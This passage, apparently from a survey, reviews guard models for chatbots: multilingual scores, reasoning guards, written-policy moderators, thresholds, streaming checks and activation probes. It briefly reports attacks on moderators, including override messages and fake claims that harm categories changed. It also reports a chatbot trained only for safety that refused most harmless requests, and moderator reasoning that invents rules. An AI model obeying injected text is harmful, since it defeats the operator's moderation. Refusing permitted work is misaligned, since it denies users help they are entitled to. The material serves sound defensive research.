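An English guard model can fail almost completely in another language. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* tested guard models on toxic prompts in many languages. WildGuard scored 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic, while PolyGuard scored 91.2 in English and 84.9 in Arabic. About three quarters of PolyGuard's 1.91 million training examples are machine translations of WildGuard's, so the comparison suggests that translating existing examples works well. The two also have different base models, which probably explains some of the gap.

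Kumar and colleagues checked whether translation had changed the meaning of their examples. Three people rated each of 50 examples in every language. They gave the translations an average of 81 out of 100, and the majority label for the English text almost always matched the label for its translation, with an agreement score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. The raters' agreement with each other about what was harmful was only 0.46, so disagreement about harm is a bigger problem for these labels than translation.

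Translating English data can't add harmful requests that English speakers didn't make. PolyGuard's remaining examples, about 430,000, come from real conversations in several languages. These most often involve sexual content and sex crimes, whereas the translated examples mostly concern non-violent crime and hate. Kumar and colleagues trained models on each kind of data separately and on both together. They report that adding the real conversations made the models more robust across different kinds of text, including text that mixes languages. The new topics may have helped as much as the natural wording.

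*PL-Guard* (2025) tests guard models in Polish. It notes that PolyGuard relies heavily on machine translation and argues that significant gaps remain for languages with a medium amount of training data.

A moderator's high score in a language can also come from its policy. On Chinese requests, the largest Qwen3Guard averages 85.1 and PolyGuard 68.4. However, one of the three test sets is Alibaba's own collection on politically sensitive topics, on which PolyGuard scored 48.3. Without that set, the averages are about 83 and 78. If Qwen3Guard is also run in strict mode throughout, both models average about 78.

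### How a guard model learns to reason

A reasoning guard model first writes a few sentences about what the user wants, what the chatbot provided and whether that breaks the policy, then gives a label.

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained such a model in two stages. They gave GPT-4o about 127,000 examples from existing datasets, with the correct labels, and had it write the reasoning steps that lead to those labels, an average of 3.6 per example. They then used ordinary fine-tuning to teach the guard model to produce both the steps and the labels.

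In the second stage, the model judged each example several times. The researchers set aside the examples it got right every time or wrong every time. The remaining examples, with mixed verdicts, were close to the model's dividing line between safe and unsafe. The researchers then used these to train the model to prefer a correct attempt to an incorrect one, and gave more weight to examples it had mostly got wrong.

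RSafe's developers tell a language model to reason about the policy and then answer, and they train it without needing reasoning written by another model. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards each attempt partly for following the required format and partly for giving the correct label. Suppose these parts are worth 0.1 and 0.9, and three attempts all follow the format, but only two give the correct label. The rewards are 1, 1 and 0.1, which average 0.7. Training makes the two attempts above the average more likely and the third less likely.

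The program never checks the reasoning. Because there are only two possible labels, an attempt with poor reasoning will often reach the right one by luck and receive the full reward. *RSafe* reports that the method matches leading guard models with limited public data, and that it performs better on new harm categories and jailbreaks. Reasoning should help most in those cases, because the model can't rely on having seen something similar.

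### Does the reasoning improve detection?

Generalist models allow the cleanest test of reasoning, because the same model can judge with and without it. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, telling GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its average score from 70.0 to 78.0 on requests and from 69.4 to 74.5 on answers. The same instruction raised GPT-4's scores by less than one point. Both models are old, but the results show that the benefit can vary greatly between models.

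GuardReasoner's lead over WildGuard, which gives only labels, is harder to attribute to reasoning. GuardReasoner's 8-billion-parameter version averaged 81.1 on requests, against WildGuard's 78.0. The average weights each dataset by its size, and GuardReasoner led by eight points on the largest, ToxicChat, after training on that dataset's training portion. Recalculated without ToxicChat, the averages are 82.7 for GuardReasoner and 83.0 for WildGuard. On WildGuardTest, GuardReasoner scored 89.2 and WildGuard 88.9, and both had trained on the matching training data.

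GuardReasoner judges chatbot answers better than WildGuard but no better than Qwen3Guard, the best label-only model. Zhu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on GuardReasoner, report average scores on text of 77.3 for GuardReasoner, 74.7 for WildGuard and 78.8 for Qwen3Guard in strict mode. Qwen3Guard was trained on about nine times as many examples as GuardReasoner, so more data may help as much as reasoning does.

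TRACE, the 2026 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares more recent models on the same items, and its researchers don't present a moderator of their own. It contains 5,000 sets of a request, a chatbot's reasoning and its final answer, with labels from a vote of three language models. Some of the 18 guard models scored as follows:

| Guard model | Explains its verdict | Requests | Chatbot's reasoning | Final answers |
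|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8 billion | Yes | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |
| PolyGuard, 8 billion | No | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | No | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| Octopus, 14 billion | Yes | 82.6 | 80.1 | 82.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 0.6 billion | Yes | 88.2 | 76.6 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | No | 85.5 | 71.8 | 81.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | Yes | 87.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
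| WildGuard, 7 billion | No | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 |
| PolyGuard, 0.5 billion | No | 83.5 | 65.9 | 68.7 |

A model that explains its verdicts ranked first on final answers, but two much larger models that also explain theirs ranked below PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard. The explaining models did relatively well on chatbots' reasoning, which is long and often ends with a different conclusion from the one it starts with. Reasoning may help a moderator follow such text, but too few models were tested to be sure.

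Even the leader, YuFeng-XGuard, would raise many false alarms in ordinary use. It missed 10.6% of unsafe final answers and flagged 14.8% of safe ones. If 1% of answers were unsafe, about 94% of its flags would be wrong. Reasoning also didn't prevent its score on final answers from falling to 35 when requests were disguised by an encoding.

The explanations are a poor guide to which words caused a flag. Wu and colleagues compared them with the passages that the labelling models had quoted as evidence, and the best overlap on final answers was 13.7 out of 100. The measure counts shared words, so a correct paraphrase gets a lower score. A human reviewer could still find such a paraphrase useful, but would have to look for the offending sentence.

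Reasoning also makes a moderator generate much more text. If GuardReasoner's published length of 134 per step is in characters, its training examples contain about 480 characters of reasoning, compared with a word or two for a plain verdict. Zhu and colleagues tried to limit this by reducing the reward for overlong reasoning, but only when the model had judged both the request and the answer correctly, so it could still reason at length on examples it got wrong.

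### Why the causes are hard to separate

Two guard models from different developers usually differ in base model, training data and size at once, so it's hard to tell which of these causes a difference in performance. In TRACE, PolyGuard's larger version beats its smaller one by 15.5 points on final answers, while Qwen3Guard's largest beats its smallest by 2.1. Size can't explain why these gaps differ, and neither can the number of training examples, since PolyGuard had more.

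ExpGuard's developers isolated the effect of the base model by training three models of similar size, from Alibaba, Meta and Mistral, on the same data. The overall averages were almost identical, at 87.6, 87.3 and 87.2, but scores on specialist answers ranged from 89.1 to 92.7. That 3.6-point gap is larger than many of the leads developers report for new methods.

Developers also reported most of these gains themselves, and some ran each test only once, as Kumar and colleagues did because of the cost. To test reasoning more rigorously, researchers could train two copies of the same base model on the same labelled exchanges, one to give only a verdict and the other to reason first. Independent researchers could then repeat this at several model sizes and compare detection rates on new chatbot answers at the same false positive rate.

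## How much depends on the policy and the threshold?

Two moderators can give opposite verdicts on the same message, and each can be right under its own policy. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, WildGuard has an F1 of 89.4 for requests on Aegis, and ShieldGemma-9B has 70.3. On OpenAI's moderation set the order reverses, with 72.1 for WildGuard and 82.1 for ShieldGemma. Alibaba's team attributes WildGuard's drop to its policy, which fits the labels in Aegis but is too strict for OpenAI's set. A gap of 10 or 20 points between two moderators may therefore come more from their rules than from how accurately they apply them.

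### What the rules cover

Qwen3Guard has nine categories: violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, copyright and, for requests only, jailbreaks. NVIDIA's NemoGuard is based on Aegis 2.0, whose categories include copyright, unauthorised advice and high-risk government decisions, according to *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI uses language models to grade chatbot answers, and its *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports their results under hate, harassment, extremism, self-harm, sexual content, personal data and illicit advice.

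Qwen3Guard's and NemoGuard's policies both cover copyright violations, such as a chatbot copying out a whole novel, but OpenAI's list has no category for copyright. Of the three, only NemoGuard's policy lists unauthorised advice. Categories with similar names can also differ in scope. Qwen3Guard's violence category includes depictions of violence as well as instructions, so a battle scene in a novel could fall under it.

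The largest gap is on political content. Qwen3Guard's rules forbid spreading false claims about governments, historical events and public figures. On Alibaba's own Chinese test of such requests, the largest Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 88.6, while NemoGuard has 5.7. Language explains only part of the gap, because NemoGuard scores 60.7 on a Chinese translation of WildGuardTest. RealHarm has the same problem, because it judged moderators by its own categories rather than theirs.

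### Rules for particular fields

Banks, law firms and schools have rules that general lists of unsafe content leave out. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a test dataset built from more than 150 policy documents in eight fields, including finance, law, education and social media. It is unrelated to the multilingual guard model PolyGuard. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 rules, prompted models with less safety training to write messages that break those rules, and then generated safe messages on the same topics.

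The main results give F1 and recall, not accuracy. On finance, F1 ranged from 0 to 90.4 across 19 moderators. IBM's Granite Guardian 3B scored highest, while ShieldGemma-2B, Azure's service and OpenAI's older text service all had a recall of zero. Many of the finance rules probably fall outside ShieldGemma's narrow policy. A single moderator's F1 can vary almost as much between fields. Llama Guard 4 scored 83.5 on cybersecurity and 6.0 on the European Union's data protection law.

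Llama Guard 3-1B probably flagged messages at random, so its scores don't support Kang and colleagues' conclusion that larger models aren't always better. It averaged 48.5, against 42.3 for the 8-billion-parameter version. But half of the messages are safe, so flagging them by coin toss would score about 50. The small model scored between 46 and 52 in every field, and its precision, calculated from F1 and recall, is always close to 50%.

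### Learned rules and written rules

An operator has to retrain a guard model with fixed categories to change its rules, but can change the rules of a model that reads a written policy by editing the policy. Hoover and colleagues give the example of Air Canada, which was legally responsible for refunds its chatbot had mistakenly offered. An operator could forbid such offers by adding one line to a written policy, though no standard list of harms includes them.

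A model won't necessarily apply a policy it is given. Hoover and colleagues used Llama Guard 3's support for custom categories to give it the rules in their test, and its F1 was 13.1. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) later ran the same test on Qwen3Guard-8B with the policy included in its input, and it caught 6 of 267 violations. Both models apparently kept to the categories they had learned.

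General-purpose models can have this problem too. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, writes that even leading models tend to judge by their own safety training. His company, Zentropi, trained a model called CoPE to follow the supplied text instead. Feng and colleagues trained a model to do the same, using sets of examples in which the policy changes but the recorded behaviour stays the same, so the model has to read the policy to find the right answer.

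### How gpt-oss-safeguard reaches a verdict

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what breaks the rules and what doesn't, and four to six labelled borderline examples.

The library chatbot's policy could require the model to flag answers that reveal a book's ending. It would define an ending as the culprit, the final twist or the fate of a main character, and allow anything from the first half of the book. Its examples might be "It was the gardener", labelled 1 for a violation, and "The gardener finds the body in chapter one", labelled 0.

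The operator sends this policy as the system message, which holds the model's standing instructions, and sends the chatbot's answer as the user message. The model compares the answer with the policy's definitions and examples, writing its reasoning in a separate channel. It then returns a verdict in the format specified in the policy, which can be a single digit, the number of the broken rule, or a label with a short justification. The operator can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

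The guide suggests 400 to 600 tokens for a policy, although the model can handle about 10,000. It advises against vague words such as "usually" and recommends stating which rule takes precedence when two conflict. A prompt can contain several policies, though this lowers accuracy by a small but meaningful amount.

OpenAI tested the models on its own data and on two public sets:

| Model | Right on every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
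|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal version | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The first column is stricter than ordinary accuracy because each message comes with several policies, and a model gets credit only if it is right about all of them. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy would score 46%. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used.

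Training the gpt-oss models to follow policies raised this score by 11 to 14 points, but F1 on the public sets by only 2.5 to 4. The benefit is therefore largest when the rules are numerous or unusual. Fixed categories work at least as well for standard kinds of harm. The 20-billion-parameter version scored slightly below every size of Qwen3Guard on chatbots' final answers in the test by Wu and colleagues.

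OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which also needs more time and computing power. The model's written reasoning can include invented content, even rules that aren't in the policy, so a reviewer who relies on that reasoning has to check it against the policy.

A moderator that follows written instructions may also follow instructions hidden in the message it is judging. In a test with user messages written to override the system message, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI ran this test with the models acting as chatbots, so it is only indirect evidence about moderation. Moderators with fixed categories can also be misled. Kang and colleagues took messages that five leading moderators had all flagged and added misleading text, including false claims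 that the harm categories had changed. On average, WildGuard missed 20% of the altered messages and Granite Guardian 5B missed 93%.

### DynaGuard and AdaGuard

DynaGuard is a smaller guard model that also reads the operator's rules. Hoover and colleagues trained it partly on DynaBench, their collection of invented policies and conversations, with rules such as "Do not give discounts". The test set has 543 conversations and policies of up to 91 rules. On it, DynaGuard-8B scored an F1 of 73.1, compared with 70.1 for GPT-4o-mini and 20.9 for WildGuard.

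Learning to follow arbitrary rules can reduce accuracy on standard harms. Hoover and colleagues trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model on different data and tested each on WildGuard's test set and DynaBench. The version trained only on standard safety examples scored 79.6 on WildGuard's set and 33.3 on DynaBench. The version trained only on invented policies scored 68.0 and 75.4, and the one trained on an equal mix scored 77.2 and 66.7.

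AdaGuard, from September 2026, extends the approach to agents, language models that use tools such as email. It gives a verdict and names the rules an agent broke. Feng and colleagues tested it on DynaBench and on their own dataset, AdaptiveSafety. The rates below follow from the precision and recall they report.

| Moderator | DynaBench: violations caught | DynaBench: false positive rate | AdaptiveSafety: violations caught | AdaptiveSafety: false positive rate |
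|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 9% | 94% | 42% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 69% | 9% | 73% | 45% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 75% | 21% | 82% | 3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 2% | 0% | 26% | 8% |

DynaGuard and AdaGuard each have a much lower false positive rate on the dataset their own developers made. On the other dataset, DynaGuard's rate is five times as high and AdaGuard's is seven times as high. Both can take new policies as input, but neither applies them equally well across datasets, so an operator needs to test a model on the operator's own policy before relying on it.

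### Moving the threshold

With the policy fixed, the operator still has to set the threshold. Suppose a moderator has scored ten of the library chatbot's answers, five of which reveal something about an ending:

| Chatbot's answer | Correct label | Score | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was the gardener." | Unsafe | 0.97 | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| "She forgives him on the last page." | Unsafe | 0.91 | Flag | Flag | Flag |
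| "The gardener finds the body in chapter one." | Safe | 0.84 | Pass | Flag | Flag |
| "Everyone else has an alibi." | Unsafe | 0.76 | Pass | Flag | Flag |
| "The narrator turns out to be his sister." | Unsafe | 0.62 | Pass | Flag | Flag |
| "The first murder happens at a wedding." | Safe | 0.55 | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| "The detective returns in the next book." | Safe | 0.41 | Pass | Pass | Flag |
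| "He was at the hospital all night." (the last missing alibi) | Unsafe | 0.33 | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| "The book has 300 pages." | Safe | 0.18 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "The library closes at six." | Safe | 0.06 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| **Detection rate** | | | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| **False positive rate** | | | 0% | 20% | 60% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 catches two more spoilers and adds one false alarm. Lowering it further to 0.3 catches one more spoiler and adds two more false alarms. A threshold of 0.5 would be worse than 0.6 because it adds a false alarm and catches no more spoilers.

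An operator can choose a threshold by labelling a sample of its own conversations, deciding what false positive rate it can accept, and using the lowest threshold that keeps false positives within that rate. A threshold chosen on other data may fail badly, as CRA-Net's preset threshold did on human-written conversations.

Some moderators return only a label, so their operators have no threshold to adjust and have to change the policy's wording instead. gpt-oss-safeguard can add "confidence: high" to a verdict, but the model generates that phrase as part of its text output.

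### Whether the scores can be trusted as probabilities

A moderator is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so about 80% of the messages it scores at 0.8 should be unsafe. The top five answers in the library example have an average score of 0.82, and four of them are unsafe, which is about what calibration predicts. If the moderator had scored all five at 0.99, it would have been overconfident, although a threshold of 0.6 would have produced the same verdicts.

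Kang and colleagues decided against using guard models' word probabilities as scores because they saw no clear evidence that the probabilities are calibrated. They didn't measure whether the models are overconfident, but the way models are trained gives some reason to suspect it. A model can keep reducing its training loss by becoming more certain about examples it already gets right, and that certainty may carry over to new messages, where it is wrong more often.

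A score's calibration depends on how common unsafe messages are. Suppose that in a test where half the messages are unsafe, 80% of the messages that score 0.8 are unsafe. That score is then four times as common among unsafe messages as among safe ones. If that ratio holds but only 1% of real messages are unsafe, the odds that a message with that score is unsafe are 4 to 99, so only about 4% of such messages would be unsafe.

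### A label between safe and unsafe

Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", gives the operator a simpler choice than setting a threshold. To create it, Alibaba's team split the training data in half and trained a strict and a permissive model on each half. They then used each pair to label the other half, and marked a message controversial when the two models disagreed. The label therefore marks messages that divide strict and permissive models, and these may not be the messages that people disagree about.

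How the operator treats the label can completely change Qwen3Guard's position in a ranking. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter version with seven guard models from other developers:

| Requests from | F1 if controversial counts as unsafe | Rank of 8 | F1 if it counts as safe | Rank of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation set | 68.8 | 8th | 81.3 | 2nd |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 1st | 76.0 | 4th |

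A version of the 4-billion-parameter model trained without the middle label scored 70.2 and 86.1 on the two sets, in each case between the scores of the original model's two modes. With the label, an operator can match stricter or looser rules without retraining. The label also allows a third response, such as sending controversial messages to a human reviewer.

### Is a stricter setting always safer?

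An operator who worries only about missed harm would choose the broadest policy and the lowest threshold, but these would also block some people's legitimate questions. Hoover and colleagues point out that a medical chatbot may need to block sexual content while still discussing anatomy, though they don't measure how often moderators fail to make that distinction.

Poly-Guard allows an estimate for education and law. Given its even split between safe and unsafe messages, the false positive rates follow from the published F1 and recall:

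| Field | Moderator | Unsafe messages caught | Safe messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Granite Guardian 3B | 84% | 27% |
| Education | MD-Judge 2 | 68% | 7% |
| Law | Llama Guard 2 | 87% | 92% |
| Law | Granite Guardian 3B | 74% | 11% |

Llama Guard 2 has the highest recall of all 19 moderators on law, but only because it flags nearly everything. In education, Granite Guardian catches 16 percentage points more of the unsafe messages than MD-Judge 2, but it also wrongly flags 20 points more of the safe ones. The safe messages are designed to resemble the unsafe ones, so ordinary questions from students or lawyers would set off fewer false alarms.

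Too much blocking can also make people less safe. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard. The policy on dangerous activities forbids encouraging teenagers to take part in viral medicine challenges, but explicitly allows explaining why the challenges are dangerous and telling someone who has taken too much medicine to contact poison control. A moderator that flagged every mention of an overdose would block that advice from reaching someone who had overdosed.

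Alibaba's team trained a small chatbot only to get "safe" verdicts from Qwen3Guard, counting controversial answers as failures. Without written-out reasoning, the chatbot then refused 96.6% of a test set of 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless requests. Even if it refused every harmful request, it must also have refused about 135 of the harmless ones, or 64%. When the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, the refusal rate fell to 5.3%. The share of safe answers fell from 100% to 98.1% according to WildGuard, but from 99.7% to 86.5% according to a larger general-purpose model. The extra refusals under safety-only training may therefore have prevented some real harm, but they also blocked most of the harmless requests.

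Moderators also often miss unsafe content. On Poly-Guard's social media messages, the 19 moderators averaged 70% precision and 48% recall. Many of them would benefit from stricter settings or broader policies.

A more precise rule can sometimes catch more harm without blocking much else. Willner describes a policy that covers requests to undress real people in existing photos but not requests for new images of fictional characters. He wrote it in about an hour with the help of his company's software and reports that it works well on real requests from the social network X. He tested it only on that dataset and expects somewhat lower accuracy on others.

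## How fast must a moderator act, and at what cost?

A moderator prevents harm only if it flags an unsafe answer before the user has read the harmful part. Checking the text while the chatbot writes it avoids a long wait, but usually lowers F1 by two or three points compared with checking the finished answer. The cheapest checks use the chatbot's internal calculations, which most outside developers can't access. An operator can also save money by running a cheap check on everything and a better one only on exchanges that look suspicious.

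### Three moments to check an answer

A chatbot writes one token at a time, and many products show the text as the chatbot writes it. Suppose the library chatbot takes ten seconds to write an answer whose last sentence names the culprit.

| When the moderator checks | What the reader sees | What harm remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| After the answer is complete, before display | Nothing for ten seconds plus the time of the check, then an answer or a refusal | Spoilers that the moderator misses |
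| While the chatbot is writing | Text appears as usual and stops if the moderator flags it | Missed spoilers, and anything shown before the flag |
| After display | The whole answer, which may then disappear | The reader already knows the culprit |

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chatbot whose moderator is built for complete answers must either delay every answer or withdraw some after users have seen them. The delay hardly matters for a one-sentence answer, but it grows with the answer's length. A check after the answer is displayed can still support human review, as Claude's self-assessment does, or stop the next turn.

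### Checking every token

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard runs alongside the chatbot. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the guard model first labels the user's message, and the application decides whether to continue. If it does, the chatbot starts writing, and each token goes to the guard model immediately. The guard model's last layer produces a list of numbers that represents the token and everything before it. A small classifier attached to that layer converts the numbers into probabilities for the labels safe, controversial and unsafe.

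The system flags an answer when the guard model labels two tokens in a row unsafe or controversial, so a single flagged token can't stop the answer. If the chatbot writes "The culprit was the gardener, who", the guard model might label "gardener" and the comma unsafe. By then the reader has seen "gardener", unless the application holds back the latest few words in a buffer. In one test, Alibaba's team used a buffer of 40 tokens.

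The streaming version processes each token once. The complete-message version would have to reprocess all the text so far at every check. If it checked a 320-token answer after every 32 tokens, it would process 1,760 tokens in total.

### Finding where the harm begins

Most training data has only one label per answer. If a guard model learned to treat every token in an unsafe answer as unsafe, it would start flagging words like "The". Alibaba's team therefore looks for the token at which each answer becomes unsafe.

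The team cuts the answer after each token and has several language models continue from there. The complete-message version of Qwen3Guard classifies the results. If at least 85% are unsafe or controversial, another model checks the cut text alone, with an instruction not to guess what comes next. The harmful content is taken to start at the first token where both tests indicate harm, and that token and all later ones get the answer's original label.

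The second test matters for text such as "The culprit was". Almost every continuation would name someone, but the text hasn't revealed anything yet.

*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes StreamGuard, a moderator trained to flag a partial answer that is likely to become harmful. Four language models each write four continuations of the partial answer, and the average harm score of the 16 becomes the training target. If the answer so far is "The culprit was", and 14 continuations name the culprit and score 1 while the other two score 0, the target is 0.875. StreamGuard can then stop the answer before the name appears, but it might also stop a chatbot that was about to write "someone I can't reveal."

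Labels that mark where harm begins may improve a moderator's speed more than its detection rate. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) describes a lightweight check for locally run chatbots. With these labels, the check detected 83.6% of unsafe answers at a 5% false positive rate, with a median delay of 5 tokens. Without them, it detected 85.0%, with a median delay of 25 tokens. This comparison comes from a single pilot run.

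### Checking every sentence

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks whole sentences because a single token carries little meaning. The chatbot writes its first sentence into a hidden buffer. While it writes the second, SentGuard reads the user's request and the first sentence, then releases or blocks that sentence. Each later check covers all the text so far. The reader stays about one sentence behind the chatbot and never sees unchecked text. The wait is short if SentGuard can check a sentence faster than the chatbot writes the next one.

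To train SentGuard, Yu and colleagues built a dataset of 62,000 full and partial conversations. They cut off unsafe answers most often around the first sentence with evidence of harm, so that the model would learn to recognise when an answer becomes unsafe.

Averaged over five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones. On the four test sets that other researchers made, it compares with the 8-billion-parameter streaming Qwen3Guard as follows:

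| Test set | Qwen3Guard: caught within two sentences | Qwen3Guard: false positive rate | SentGuard: caught within two sentences | SentGuard: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 76.6% | 10.8% | 83.5% | 7.9% |
| Safe-RLHF | 92.0% | 15.3% | 98.3% | 15.2% |
| XSTest | 89.7% | 3.8% | 92.3% | 4.6% |
| WildGuardTest | 52.8% | 4.0% | 88.7% | 4.5% |

SentGuard is faster on all four, and the false positive rates are mostly similar. Those rates are high for a system that interrupts people. If 1% of answers were unsafe and SentGuard performed at its average rates, about nine in ten of its flags would be wrong.

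### How much accuracy does an early check lose?

The two versions of Qwen3Guard give the most direct comparison, because they share a base model and a policy. These are their average F1 scores on answers, using whichever of strict and loose mode did better on each test set:

| Answers in | Size (parameters) | Finished answer | Streaming | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6 billion | 82.0 | 79.2 | 2.8 |
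| English | 8 billion | 83.9 | 81.1 | 2.8 |
| Chinese | 0.6 billion | 84.9 | 81.9 | 3.0 |
| Chinese | 8 billion | 87.1 | 85.0 | 2.1 |
| Many languages | 0.6 billion | 74.2 | 70.6 | 3.6 |
| Many languages | 8 billion | 77.6 | 75.8 | 1.8 |

The larger streaming model also scores 1.7 points lower on English requests, which both versions read in full. Seeing only part of the answer therefore probably doesn't explain the whole loss, and some of it may come from replacing a written verdict with a small classifier.

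A moderator trained on complete answers can flag far more safe content by mistake when it runs on unfinished text. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter moderator on complete answers, then ran it on each answer again after every token. Its false positive rate rose from 7% to 37%. Their streaming monitor, trained with labels for individual words, had a false positive rate of about 2%.

That monitor also scored higher than the same-sized moderator did on finished answers, but this doesn't show that partial text is enough, because a smaller whole-answer moderator, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat both. The test answers came from the same collection as the training data, so performance on other data could be worse.

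*FreoStream* (2026) argues that streaming guard models block too much sensitive but harmless text, and become less reliable against jailbreaks, because they can't see what comes next. For instance, an answer about a dangerous trend may look like encouragement until it reaches the sentence that warns against it.

### How early do they catch it?

Published figures suggest that streaming checks act quickly. Li and colleagues' monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average. *PGuard* (2026), which covers chatbots that also handle images, reports that 86.3% of the unsafe answers it detected triggered a flag within the first 10% of the text.

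These percentages mean little unless we know where in the answer the harm started. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) notes that most unsafe answers in existing tests turn harmful near the beginning. A moderator that reacts to the user's request, or flags everything immediately, would therefore appear fast.

Alibaba's timing test can't show how often a moderator flags safe answers by mistake, because all 813 of its answers are unsafe. Annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in each answer, and the streaming Qwen3Guard's first flag fell within that sentence in about 86% of them. Kavumba and colleagues later used the same answers but counted any flag up to the end of the marked sentence as on time. StreamGuard was on time for 92.6%, late for 2.5% and missed 4.9%, while Qwen3Guard was on time for 89.9%, late for 2.2% and missed 7.9%. The marked sentence was the first one in 91% of the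 answers, which left little room to flag too early, and a program that flagged the first token of every answer would get a perfect score under Kavumba and colleagues' rule.

Other evidence suggests that some flags come too early. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, had people mark the first harmful token in 300 answers. Both the streaming Qwen3Guard and the monitor from Li and colleagues tended to stop answers before that point. Fang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their finding fits the weakness in the timing test.

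A better test would include long harmless openings. SingStreamBench, introduced with SingProbe, does this, but it may favour SingProbe. *Run One, Get Two* points out that the same language model labelled both the benchmark and SingProbe's training data. On SingStreamBench, SingProbe has an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.945 for Qwen3Guard. But on Alibaba's 813 answers, at a 5% false positive rate, SingProbe detects 71.8%, compared with 84.7% for Qwen3Guard.

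Chatbots' written-out reasoning is harder to check quickly. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about two thirds of 569 answers with reasoning.

### Reading the chatbot's activations

Some moderators use the chatbot's activations, the numbers its layers calculate for each token to choose the next one. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from these numbers whether the conversation is harmful.

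*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes Anthropic's version, a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. If a chatbot has 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe processes 188,416 numbers for each token. This takes about 377,000 calculations, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many. The probe needs so few calculations because the chatbot has already done most of the processing needed to interpret the text.

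The training labels cover whole exchanges, but the probe has to make a prediction at every token. Suppose two exchanges start with the same harmless paragraph and only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph, since half the exchanges that start with it are labelled harmful.

Anthropic avoids this by giving more weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most suspicious. Each token's weight is proportional to e^score, so three tokens scoring −3, 0 and 3 get about 0.2%, 5% and 95% of the weight. The probe can then score the shared paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm. Anthropic also averages the scores over 16 tokens during training, so one odd token has less effect.

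In Anthropic's tests on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes.

An outside developer often can't use a probe, because a chatbot company's API usually returns text without the activations, though developers who run a downloadable chatbot on their own computers can access them. Kavumba and colleagues add that a probe depends on one version of one model, so a new version may need a new probe.

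Fang and colleagues avoid this problem by reading the activations of a guard model that processes the chatbot's text. Their method, NExT-Guard, selects about 32 internal features that are more active on unsafe examples and monitors them as the text arrives. It averages an F1 of 84.3 on answers, against 77.0 for the best other streaming system, but the lead comes from one of the three datasets, Safe-RLHF. Without that dataset, NExT-Guard averages about 82 and the 4-billion-parameter streaming Qwen3Guard about 84. NExT-Guard also requires running a guard model, so it takes much more computation than a probe on the chatbot.

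### A cheap check before an expensive one

Two-stage systems, such as Anthropic's newer classifiers, use the stronger moderator only for suspicious exchanges. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the approach to a 2001 paper on object detection, in which a first step that used little computation rejected most negative examples.

Suppose an operator has 1,000,000 exchanges to check. The first check costs one unit per exchange and passes 5% of them to a second check, which costs 20 units per exchange. That ratio is realistic, since Waibl and colleagues found that leading proprietary generalist models cost ten to a hundred times as much as specialised moderators for detecting jailbreaks. Each check costs 1,000,000 units in total, because the second receives only 50,000 exchanges. Together they cost twice as much as the first check alone and a tenth as much as running the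 second on everything.

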